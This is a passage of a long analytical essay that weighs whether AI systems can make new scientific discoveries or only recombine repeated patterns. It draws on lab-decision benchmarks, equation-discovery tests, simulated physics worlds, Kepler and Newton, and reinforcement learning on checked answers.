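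The search record supports independent discovery. The agent noticed the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and then had to count them and look for relatives. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a model that had learned about the system in training might be more likely to look in the right place without recording why. Outsiders can't rule that out without knowing what was in the training data.

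An experiment can confirm a result without showing that it is new. At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots make and test materials around the clock. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a 2023 paper in *Nature* credited the lab with making dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed. Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, wants to know whether it is possible to build "an AI that acts like a scientist". For now, people there still set the direction of research.

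### A better number or an explanation

Improving a measured quantity can be just as useful as finding out how something works, but it is a different achievement. An explanation lets researchers predict results in cases that nobody has tried. The cloning study ended with a protocol that produces 79 times as many clones, but researchers would have to try it with a different plasmid or different cells to learn how well it works there.

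Working out what a newly found pattern does can take decades, as it did with CRISPR. Researchers in Osaka reported odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 but did not know what they were for. In 2005, several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Two years later, a team at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria that survive a virus's attack can add a piece of its DNA between the repeats, and that adding or removing such pieces changes which viruses the bacteria resist. Biologists could then make a reasonable guess about a bacterium's resistance by reading its DNA. Researchers began using CRISPR to edit DNA only after that.

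ART is a little past the stage that CRISPR had reached in 1987, since biologists already know that ART's repeats produce RNA. Harrington is right that most of the work remains to be done. But people took 20 years to get from CRISPR's repeats to the 2007 experiment, so the lack of an explanation for ART five weeks after the announcement is very weak evidence about whether AI could find one.

None of the three cases shows the open-ended understanding that, according to the repetition argument, AI cannot reach. The Ginkgo project is the furthest from it, because the best mixture could succeed completely without anyone knowing why it worked. The cloning study comes a little closer. GPT-5 proposed two proteins and explained why they should help each other, and the experiments showed that both were necessary. But the explanation relied entirely on known biochemistry and covers only one step in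 one laboratory method.

Of the three systems, ART comes closest to addressing Battleday and Gershman's hard problem, which begins with deciding which phenomena need explaining. The agent picked one out of an enormous database without being told what an interesting oddity would look like. That is a small part of the hard problem, and the search for reverse transcriptases had already narrowed the candidates, but it is more than either of the other systems did, since both had a score to improve from the start.

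Harrington suggested that AI companies should set a high bar now, so that everyone will appreciate it when an AI system discovers a fundamentally new biological mechanism. This standard is also useful for testing the repetition argument, because it specifies in advance what kind of novelty would count. ART might be such a test. If it works unlike any known system, and Claude proposes the mechanism before the scientists do, it would be hard to maintain that AI can succeed only where problems repeat.

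## Deciding what experiment to run next

In the cloning and protein projects, GPT-5 had a number to improve, and an experiment soon showed whether each change had helped. Most laboratory decisions are harder to judge. A biologist has a few results, some of which conflict, and must choose among experiments that may each take weeks. It can take months to learn whether the choice was good.

One way to test AI on such decisions is to take old laboratory records, give a model everything the scientists knew on a certain day, withhold what they did next, and compare the model's choice with theirs. Published papers are a poor source for this because scientists write them knowing how the work turned out, and tend to leave out experiments they considered and rejected. The papers may also be in the model's training data. Unpublished records largely avoid both problems. A model could still have seen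 the answer, since scientists sometimes share their work with chatbots, as Mestre's team in Copenhagen did, but this is very unlikely.

### Twenty decisions from a laboratory's files

The company Gamow Labs built a test of this kind from drug discovery and genomics records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes 20 tasks, each of which stops where the laboratory had to make a decision. An agent gets the records from before that point and has to commit to a next step. Its score is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that it meets. Gamow Labs based these criteria on the laboratory's actual decision.

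Five agents tried each task once. On average, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task, while Opus took 35. The other three agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for Astra runs from 34% to 48%.

The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, such as what a measurement represents, and 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them. Of the 70 criteria for experiment design, Opus met the most, 9%, and Astra met 3%. Astra met nearly half of the other criteria, so its overall score combines fairly good interpretation with very poor planning.

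Astra met 52% of the 23 criteria on a task's core decision. This is not a clear exception, because some of those decisions are about how to interpret data, such as which RNA molecules might code for proteins, rather than what to do next.

The grading assumes that the laboratory chose well. Sometimes two experiments are equally sensible, and a laboratory runs one of them because it already has the materials. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, from the laboratory software company Benchling, mentions that building such tests well involves separating idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning. No agent met 182 of LabBench's 406 criteria, and some of those may reflect one laboratory's habits, although biologists checked every task. Gamow Labs also reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, so the scores are a poor guide to how agents would handle typical decisions. It would be more useful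 to compare the agents' scores with those of biologists from a different laboratory who had only the same records.

### One sentence of help

Reilly and colleagues tested whether the criteria were unreasonable by returning to five core decisions that every agent had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task that pointed Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. Astra then got all five decisions right. The table shows its score on the whole task each time.

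| Decision | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Which two experiments to run next on a drug | 20% | 75% |
| Whether a model of chromosome structure holds up | 23% | 64% |
| Which RNA molecules may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| What several datasets show about a DNA pattern | 35% | 60% |
| How to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

The drug task involved four treatments that kill cells. One produced by far the strongest early signal from NF-κB, a set of proteins that switches genes on when a cell is under stress. The records did not show whether this signal helps kill the cells or merely accompanies their death.

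A little arithmetic shows why that question should come first. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and that blocking NF-κB would save the cells with a probability of 90% if it is a cause and 10% if it is a bystander. Whichever result comes back, the biologist will then be 90% sure of one explanation. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

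which is 1 for p = 0.5 and about 0.47 for p = 0.9. The experiment therefore removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. An experiment that would come out the same way under both explanations removes none, however interesting the measurement may be.

Four of the five agents proposed a test of NF-κB, but all four ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

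In the sequencing task, the agents had to choose a reaction condition from a graph of DNA fragment sizes. An enzyme called Tn5 cuts DNA into pieces short enough to sequence, and the laboratory had tried different amounts of enzyme and different times. One condition gave pieces that were mostly about 210 base pairs long (a base pair is one letter of DNA), with few long ones. Another peaked at 238 but had a broad shoulder of pieces extending past 1,000, which meant much of the DNA was still uncut. All five agents chose the second condition because of its larger peak. When given the hint to consider the whole distribution of sizes, Astra chose the first condition, as the laboratory had. Astra could evidently read the graph well enough, so its first answer had some other cause.

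Gamow Labs tried each hint only once, so luck may have helped, but it probably can't explain the whole result. Even if Astra had a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. This seems right about the biology, since the hints contained none. But whoever wrote the hints knew which evidence mattered. Working that out was most of the task, and the models may not have managed it alone. By Gowers's measure, which counts the hints an expert would need, Astra needed one more sentence to reach the answer, but in research there is usually nobody to supply it.

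The result is some evidence against the repetition argument. Advice to distinguish causation from correlation must be among the most repeated in science, so a model that succeeds through repetition ought to have followed it here. A defender could reply that the training data includes this advice many times but very few examples of anyone applying it to raw data, because laboratories don't publish records of how they chose between experiments.

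That reply is plausible, and researchers could test it by training a model on decisions from some laboratories and evaluating the model on decisions from others. The reply also serves the interests of Gamow Labs, which offers to produce more such tasks for AI developers.

### Forecasting a result

To choose experiments by how much they would learn from them, researchers need decent forecasts of the results. If a biologist is 95% sure of a result, running the experiment removes only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty on average, even if it settles the question completely.

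OpenAI has an exploratory test of such forecasts, called Bio-Probe. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its description from the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks. Seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. For each result, the model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

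A model can't forecast Bio-Probe results correctly by remembering them, but it could still draw on similar experiments in the literature, as a human expert would. Scientists tend to test hypotheses they believe, so a forecaster who always predicts success may do rather well, and that is a better baseline than a coin toss.

One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If experiments supported 15 of the 21 hypotheses, someone who always answered 71% would score about 0.20 without reading any of them. A model would have to score lower than that to be useful.

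The sample is also very small. A person tossing a coin would get at least 14 of 21 right about 9% of the time. Bio-Probe could identify a model that predicts results very well or not at all, but measuring any ability in between would take many more unpublished results.

### Changing course after a surprise

LabBench and Bio-Probe each stop after one answer, while a scientist has to respond to the result. Some earlier studies suggested that language-model agents are insensitive to experimental feedback. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, by Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotechnology company Owkin (2026), reports 800 runs that tested this. The runs used data from Cell Painting, a method that stains several parts of a cell so that software can measure how a treatment changes them. An agent that updated its hypotheses after each round of results made 53.4%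 more discoveries than a system that had to rely on what it had absorbed in training.

If a model could only retrieve what its training data contained, the results should have made no difference. They did make a difference, which counts against the repetition argument where new empirical facts are concerned. But a screen of this kind is relatively easy to learn from, because the agent gets several rounds that all produce the same sort of data.

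Models had less success with real equipment. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "the AI scientist's last hurdle", describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, a test that 13 research groups released in November. Seven models ran 4,079 experiments in automated laboratories. In one type of task, a model had to mix several liquids to match a target color, usually within 12 rounds. At the Sydney laboratory, 3 of 54 runs with four ingredients and none of the 54 runs with eight met the strict target.

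GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on such optimization tasks in simulation and 16.46 in the laboratory. Mixing colors is equally familiar in both settings, so noisy measurements and imperfect equipment are a more likely cause of the gap than a lack of repetition.

In some runs, the equipment began dispensing the wrong volumes partway through, without warning to the model. Models got back to the target range in 12 of 20 such runs. Gemini, which had the best laboratory score for optimization, failed in all three of its runs. Kimi noted that its results no longer agreed but attributed this to instability or noise.

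Claude repeated an old recipe, got a clearly different result, and concluded that the system had changed. Repeating the recipe was an excellent choice of experiment, but Claude then kept combining measurements from before and after the change. It recovered only in the last round, when it stopped relying on the old data.

### Misreading the evidence

An agent can also choose a poor experiment because it has misread an image. This has little to do with the repetition argument, since a biologist could misread a photograph and still have good ideas.

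OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a test of routine lab work, on November 6. OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo drew its 100 tasks from real experiments. The agents receive raw data, such as photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. They have to interpret the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. According to DeepTech, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

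In one task, Astra had to count colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted a few empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. Models showed the same weakness when they counted mugs in Humanity's First Exam.

Another mistake looks similar but has a different cause. Biologists often check which colonies carry the right piece of DNA by copying part of it and sorting the copies by length on a gel, where they form bands. Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. Better vision would not have prevented this mistake.

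LifeSciBench, a larger test from June, allows a rough estimate of how much the files contribute. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks by 173 scientists with experience in the biotechnology or drug industry. Just over half the tasks come with figures, tables, DNA sequences or other material. A model earns points for specific claims, calculations, decisions and justifications, and passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

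The best model, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5. It passed 45.1% of the tasks that consisted only of text and 28.1% of those with files or links. OpenAI found that models have trouble extracting information from complicated figures and long sequence files. Still, GPT-Rosalind failed more than half of the tasks that had no files at all, so its problems can't all come from reading them. (These are June figures. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated October 30, covers a newer version of the model.)

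GPT-Rosalind passed 30.7% of design tasks, which was below its average. It also earned at least half the points on 109 of the 750 tasks but passed them less than a fifth of the time. OpenAI explains that a model may find the relevant evidence and still miss a key constraint, leave a calculation incomplete or fail to turn its findings into a useful decision. This last failure is much like what happened on LabBench.

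### Choosing the wrong analysis

Even when data are perfectly legible, an agent can analyze them wrongly. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a gene variant raises the level of some protein. Machine A measured 80 of the 100 people who carry the variant, and machine B measured the other 20. Of the 100 people without the variant, machine A measured 20 and machine B measured 80. If the variant has no effect and machine A reads 10 units too high, the carriers' average will be 8 units too high and the others' only 2. Comparing the two averages therefore shows a 6-unit effect that doesn't exist. The agent would get the right answer, zero, by comparing people measured on the same machine.

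GeneBench-Pro tests this kind of judgment on genetic and biological data. A model starts with raw data that may contain errors, decides at each stage what to do next, and must reach a conclusion. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* explains that OpenAI controls how the data are generated, so it knows the correct answer exactly and can grade a model without relying on another model to judge the answer. The best score at launch was 31.5%.

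The data are artificial, so there is no published analysis of them for a model to remember. But statistics courses teach students to watch for differences between machines, and a model will have read such warnings many times. If it ignores them, it has failed to recognize that a familiar method applies. Models sometimes made a similar mistake when a small change to a competition problem made the usual method fail. Such a failure would show a limit on what repetition can do for a model, but not that science needs concepts a model can't produce, because the right analysis was already in the textbooks.

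### When the idea is missing

A failure bears directly on the repetition argument only when an agent reads the evidence correctly, analyzes it sensibly, and still never thinks of the experiment it needs. A failed criterion doesn't show whether this happened. Asking each agent for a long list of possible experiments before it picks one would be a simple way to find out. If the best experiment is on the list but the agent picks another, it had the idea and ranked it badly.

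LabBench's drug task comes close to doing this, and the agents usually had the idea. Four designed the NF-κB test and put it second. The fifth apparently didn't propose it and may not have thought of it. Unfamiliarity is a weak explanation, though, since four other models with access to much the same published biology had thought of the experiment.

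## Finding a law of nature from data

In LabBench's drug task, the agents had to choose between two explanations that any biologist could have listed. In some other problems, nobody has proposed the right explanation yet. The repetition argument should be strongest for these problems, because a new law of nature doesn't appear in any existing text, and the concepts needed to state it may not either.

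### Kepler and Newton

Johannes Kepler's search for the laws of planetary motion is a good example of finding a law from data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematician Terence Tao to retell it in the interview *Terence Tao*. Astronomers of Kepler's time knew six planets, with five gaps between their orbits. There are exactly five Platonic solids, such as the cube, and in the 1590s Kepler proposed that one solid fits into each gap. To confirm this, he needed the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer whose observations were ten times more precise than any before them. The theory differed from Brahe's observations by about 10%. Kepler tried to fix it but failed, and after years of work he found that the planets move in ellipses.

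Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, a, to the time it takes to orbit, T. If a is in multiples of the Earth's distance and T is in years, then T² = a³. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³) = 11.86 Earth years, and it does.

Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, where G is a constant. One part of the law, the 1/r² dependence, follows in a short step from Kepler's third law. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates toward the Sun at 4π²r/T². By Kepler's law, T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r².

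Newton's law also covers cases about which Kepler's laws of planetary orbits give no information, such as falling apples. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as an apple on a tree, so by Newton's law it should accelerate toward the Earth 1/3,600 as fast as a falling apple, or at 9.8/3,600 = 0.0027 meters per second squared. Calculating the acceleration from the Moon's distance and its 27.3-day orbit gives the same figure.

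Patel suggested that Kepler was "a high-temperature LLM". (Temperature is a setting that makes a language model choose unlikely words more often.) Kepler spent twenty years testing possible relationships, including a theory in which each planet has its own musical notes. Patel thought a language model could do the same if it had something like Brahe's data to check its ideas against. Tao replied that ideas need an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop", and that Brahe deserves to be celebrated too.

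Too little data can also mislead. Kepler had only six planets for his third law, and Tao thinks he was lucky that they gave the right answer. Johann Bode later popularized another formula for the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units, a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. It predicted a planet at 19.6, and Uranus was found at 19.2. It predicted another at 2.8, where astronomers found the dwarf planet Ceres. But it put the planet after Uranus at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. Most astronomers now regard the formula as a fluke.

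A machine that tries enough formulas may well find regularities like Kepler's third law, along with flukes like Bode's law. It would do this by recombining known elements and checking the results against data. It is less clear whether a machine that can predict orbits has found anything like Newton's law of gravitation.

### A model that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this in four steps:

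1. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals.
2. They trained a model with 109 million parameters, built like a language model, to predict the next position. In new solar systems its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that each planet stayed where it was.
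3. They briefly trained the model on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, then had it predict the force in other cases.
4. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions of the force.

If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics to predict orbits, it should have needed very few examples to get the force right. But its predictions were poor, and the formulas derived from them made no physical sense. Vafa and colleagues derived a formula for each of five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure yielded Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a very simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

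This result supports only limited conclusions. The model was tiny by today's standards and was trained only on orbits. Its training also did little to make it learn about force, since continuing an ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will go. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the model could hardly infer it from the positions.

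Vafa and colleagues dealt with part of the last problem. They gave the model two examples of the force from each solar system in the test, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses matter more. The resulting law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

A smaller test covered three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, but did not label the forces as such. Most of the models' force predictions for the other moments were poor too. The models failed to recognize that Newton's law applied. They can't have lacked the concept, since all three must have met the law many times in training.

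### Why the model learned ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton*, a follow-up by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), traces much of the failure to how Vafa's team set up the model. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighboring positions were no more related than any other two. The model never fully learned which positions were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to find a law that depends on distance.

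Liu and colleagues gave their models ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions a model could see. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian mechanics gives a planet's next position as roughly

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + aΔt²

where a is now the acceleration. A model that sees the last two positions has everything in this formula except a, so it has to learn how the acceleration depends on position. In such a model, the researchers could read the force off the internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match). In a model that saw 100 positions, they could read the force less well (about 0.9), but they found the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly.

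So the same kind of network can end up closer to Kepler or to Newton. The model that had learned ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction alone therefore favored the regularity that repeats from orbit to orbit over the law behind it, which is good evidence for the repetition argument's second premise in models of this kind. (Such a model can still be very useful, as AlphaFold2 is without a general law of folding.)

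The Newtonian result is encouraging but limited. The model never stated a law. Liu and colleagues knew from Newton's mechanics that two positions would be enough, and they knew to look for force inside the model. Every planet in their data also orbited a sun of the same mass, so there were no masses to discover.

### New equations made of old parts

Language models are trained on so much physics that a test with real equations can't distinguish discovery from recall. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote the 239 problems in *LLM-SRBench* to avoid this. A system receives a table of data, a description of the problem and the meaning of each variable, and has to find the equation.

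For 111 problems, they disguised a known physics equation by solving it for a different variable. Newton's law of gravity, for example, would become a formula for the distance, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F), instead of the force. For the other 128, they combined known terms with invented ones. The equation for a chemical reaction's rate might include the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which rises with the concentration A at first and then falls.

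The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the disguised equations. For the invented equations, the best scores ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. The systems used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Models given only the description, without data, got almost none of the invented equations right, which suggests that memory alone helped little.

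A more lasting result is that a system can fit the data without finding the equation, as the orbit model did. On the materials problems, one system predicted the values to within 10% in 88% of cases but found the right form of the equation in only 4%.

Later systems fit the data much better. By October 2026, the system in *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matched 61.3% of the invented equations to within 1%, averaged over three language models. Finding the right form of the equation remained hard. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that every method it compares found it less than 10% of the time, though it used a different model to judge the answers.

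Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, raised a more basic problem with the invented equations. They wrote a program that has no built-in scientific knowledge. From a fixed list of standard terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials and products of two variables, it adds whichever term improves the fit most, up to five times. The table compares this program with SR-Scientist, the best published language-model system in their comparison, and with versions of the program that used terms a language model proposed.

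| Method | Fits within 1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model's terms only | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Fixed list plus language model's terms | 77.3% | 18.8% |

The first row used a different search method from the one shared by the other three, so it isn't strictly comparable. The fixed list did best, and adding the language model's suggestions didn't improve its results. When Yao and colleagues cut the list down to powers and products, the suggestions raised the share of good fits from 27.5% to 58.1%.

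The complete equations were new, but a program could build them from familiar parts without knowing what any variable meant. LLM-SRBench therefore tests recombination, and a high score on it would not show that a system can form a new concept. Low scores are also no evidence that the task requires one.

### Worlds with different physics

In a simulation, researchers can change the laws of nature themselves and let a model run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 small simulated worlds of moving particles. In some, gravity weakens with distance in an unusual way. In another, the force periodically reverses, and some contain invisible particles that act on the visible ones, as dark matter does. An agent decides where to place particles and when to measure them. It must then explain the law in words and write a program that predicts new motions. It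 passes only if both the explanation and the program are good.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single try and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36.4% within five tries. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, much as Kepler spent years moving circles around. Claude kept revising its explanations and gained more from extra experiments. (Another Claude model graded the explanations, but it preferred GPT-5.5's when both had only a few rounds, so favoritism is probably not the reason.)

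Even these two models failed in the worlds where they had to infer something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. Dark matter appears in many physics texts, so the concept was available to them. Many failures came from running too few experiments. One agent, for example, didn't measure at enough different times to discover that the force was changing. But GPT-5.5 mostly failed because it never considered the right type of law. This is closer to the missing ideas we would expect if the repetition argument were right.

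The agents in those worlds were at least told that there was a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint too in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and invited them to explore by pushing and throwing things and building tools. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics differed from ours.

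GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue about the room, its rate rose to 28.6%. Part of its difficulty was therefore the "hard problem" of deciding what needs an explanation.

In one room, a force drives a red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for ten clock counts. Astra was about to test a collision when it saw the red ball start moving on its own. It postponed the collision, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing a different ball would restart the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw motion resume in a similar way and continued with its original plan.

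The standard for success was high. In another room, Astra lost credit because it had shown that certain red balls attract each other but not how the attraction depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7% of runs but never produced a report that its experiments fully supported. A higher turn limit would probably not have helped Astra, which usually stopped after about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500.

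The laws of these rooms aren't in any textbook, so Astra's successes are evidence against the view that a model can find only what it has read. But a force that pauses after a push is an odd combination of familiar ideas, so the successes don't show that a model can come up with new concepts.

### A formula for gluons

AI has also contributed to theoretical physics about the real world, or at least close to it. In February 2026, physicists including Alexandru Lupsasca and Andrew Strominger published a result about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists work out how likely a process involving gluons is by calculating a number called its amplitude. At the simplest level of approximation, standard arguments give an amplitude of zero when one gluon spins in the opposite direction to all the others. The paper shows that these arguments fail when the gluons' momenta line up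 in a special way.

The physicists worked out the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons and got long, messy expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours.

Like Kepler's third law, the formula began as a guess from a handful of cases. Bode's guess could be tested only by observing more planets, such as Neptune, but this one could be proved because it follows from a theory that physicists already accept. For the same reason, it isn't a new law of nature, though the formula was new, as was the finding that the amplitude isn't always zero. The special alignment requires a spacetime with two dimensions of time, or momenta that are complex numbers, so no experiment can observe it directly.

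### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, cited in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). He asks whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Many of its ingredients were in print by 1911, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's observation that a person in free fall feels no weight, but someone still had to decide that gravity was a matter of geometry and find the equations. A search through formulas in Kepler's style would have had almost nothing to work with, because Newton's theory explained nearly all the available data. The main exception was Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree)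 more than Newton's law predicts.

This test specifies the required novelty in advance, as does the standard Lucas Harrington proposed for biology. If an AI passed it without any help from later texts, that would be strong evidence that AI can form new concepts.

Several groups have trained models on old text, but none of these models is a suitable candidate yet. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. General relativity was well known by then, so they instead tested whether the model could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. It wrote some correct Python programs, but all were either one line long or small changes to the examples. Its best result went a very small step beyond anything in its training data: it turned a function for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus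 sign to a minus.

*GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, ending just before Einstein's first papers on relativity. It has only 3.3 billion parameters, so its failure to discover relativity would be very weak evidence that AI can't make such discoveries.

Later knowledge is also hard to keep out of the training data. The fact that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 leaked into an earlier version of talkie, and information about the United Nations leaked into the current one. A catalog may misdate a book, or an old book may include a modern introduction, and a single footnote about curved spacetime could spoil the 1911 test. Even a perfectly dated collection might contain hints of later discoveries. The writer Gwern pointed out in an online discussion that people may have preserved and scanned certain old documents because their ideas turned out to be on the right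 track.

There may also be too little old text to train a strong model. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than today's models. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Poor scans make the text less useful, because a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learns only about 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple cleaning raises this to around 70%. Talkie's text is mostly English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German. If a model trained on text up to 1911 failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked the ability to form new concepts or was just a weak model.

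Partial success would be hard to score. A good theory can make worse predictions at first than a bad one. Tao gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's. The examiners also know the answer, and they could easily steer a model toward it with their questions.

In some cases, a numerical answer would help show whether a model had gone beyond its sources. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, and his finished theory roughly doubled that figure. A model trained only on text from before the finished theory might have read the first figure, but it would have gone beyond its sources if it derived the second.

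Mercury's orbit would be a much weaker test. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Newton's law of gravity could account for the orbit if the exponent on distance were 2.00000016 instead of 2. A model could copy Hall's exponent and match the orbit without getting any closer to general relativity.

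## Fast, cheap checking as a rival explanation

The main rival to the repetition argument is that AI has achieved so much more in mathematics than in physics because checking is faster in mathematics, whether or not the problems are familiar. A computer can check most proofs written in Lean within minutes, whereas astronomers first tested Einstein's final prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919, more than three years after he made it.

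### Training on checked answers

A quick checker can pick out the right answer from many wrong ones, and companies can also use it to train a model. Since 2024, they have followed the usual training on text with reinforcement learning on checked answers. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the checker needs no human grader. The procedure is roughly this:

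1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Have the model write several different answers, say 16.
3. Run the checker, which gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
4. Shift the model's parameters so that the right answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the size of the shift depends on (reward − average) / standard deviation, calculated over the answers to one problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success gets a much stronger push. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

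When a model is trained with a check, any answer that passes earns the reward, even if nobody has written it down, whereas training on text rewards the model for predicting what people have already written.

Code and mathematics suit this method because there are a great many problems with test suites or known answers, and most checks take seconds. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives both explanations for AI agents' skill at code: automatic checking and the enormous amount of code in the training data.

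In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel adds a condition he calls "grindability". Checking whether an agent has booked an event on a website is easy, but websites block automated visitors, so an agent can't practice the same booking a thousand times. But a programmer can reset a copy of a software project to the same state as often as necessary, so if one attempt works and another fails, the difference must come from what the model did. Patel, who has no inside knowledge of the laboratories, calls this a naive theory. Repeating attempts at one problem is also different from having similar problems recur in the training data.

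### What 256 tries can do

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, the chance of getting at least one right answer is about 5% in five tries and about 92% in 256. Probably two or three of the 256 answers are right, and the user needs a checker to tell which. With a checker, a model that fails 99% of the time becomes fairly dependable, even on unfamiliar problems, as long as p is above zero.

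This is a best case, because real tries are not independent in the way the formula assumes. A model that averages 1% on a set of 100 problems might have a 1% chance at each, or it might always solve one problem and never solve the others. With 256 tries at each problem, the first model would solve about 92 problems, and the second would still solve one.

Real models are somewhere in between. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 120 problems from AIME, an American high school competition. It solved 10.3% of them on a single try and 31% within 16 tries. If it had had a 10.3% chance of solving each problem on every try, it would have solved 82% within 16 tries.

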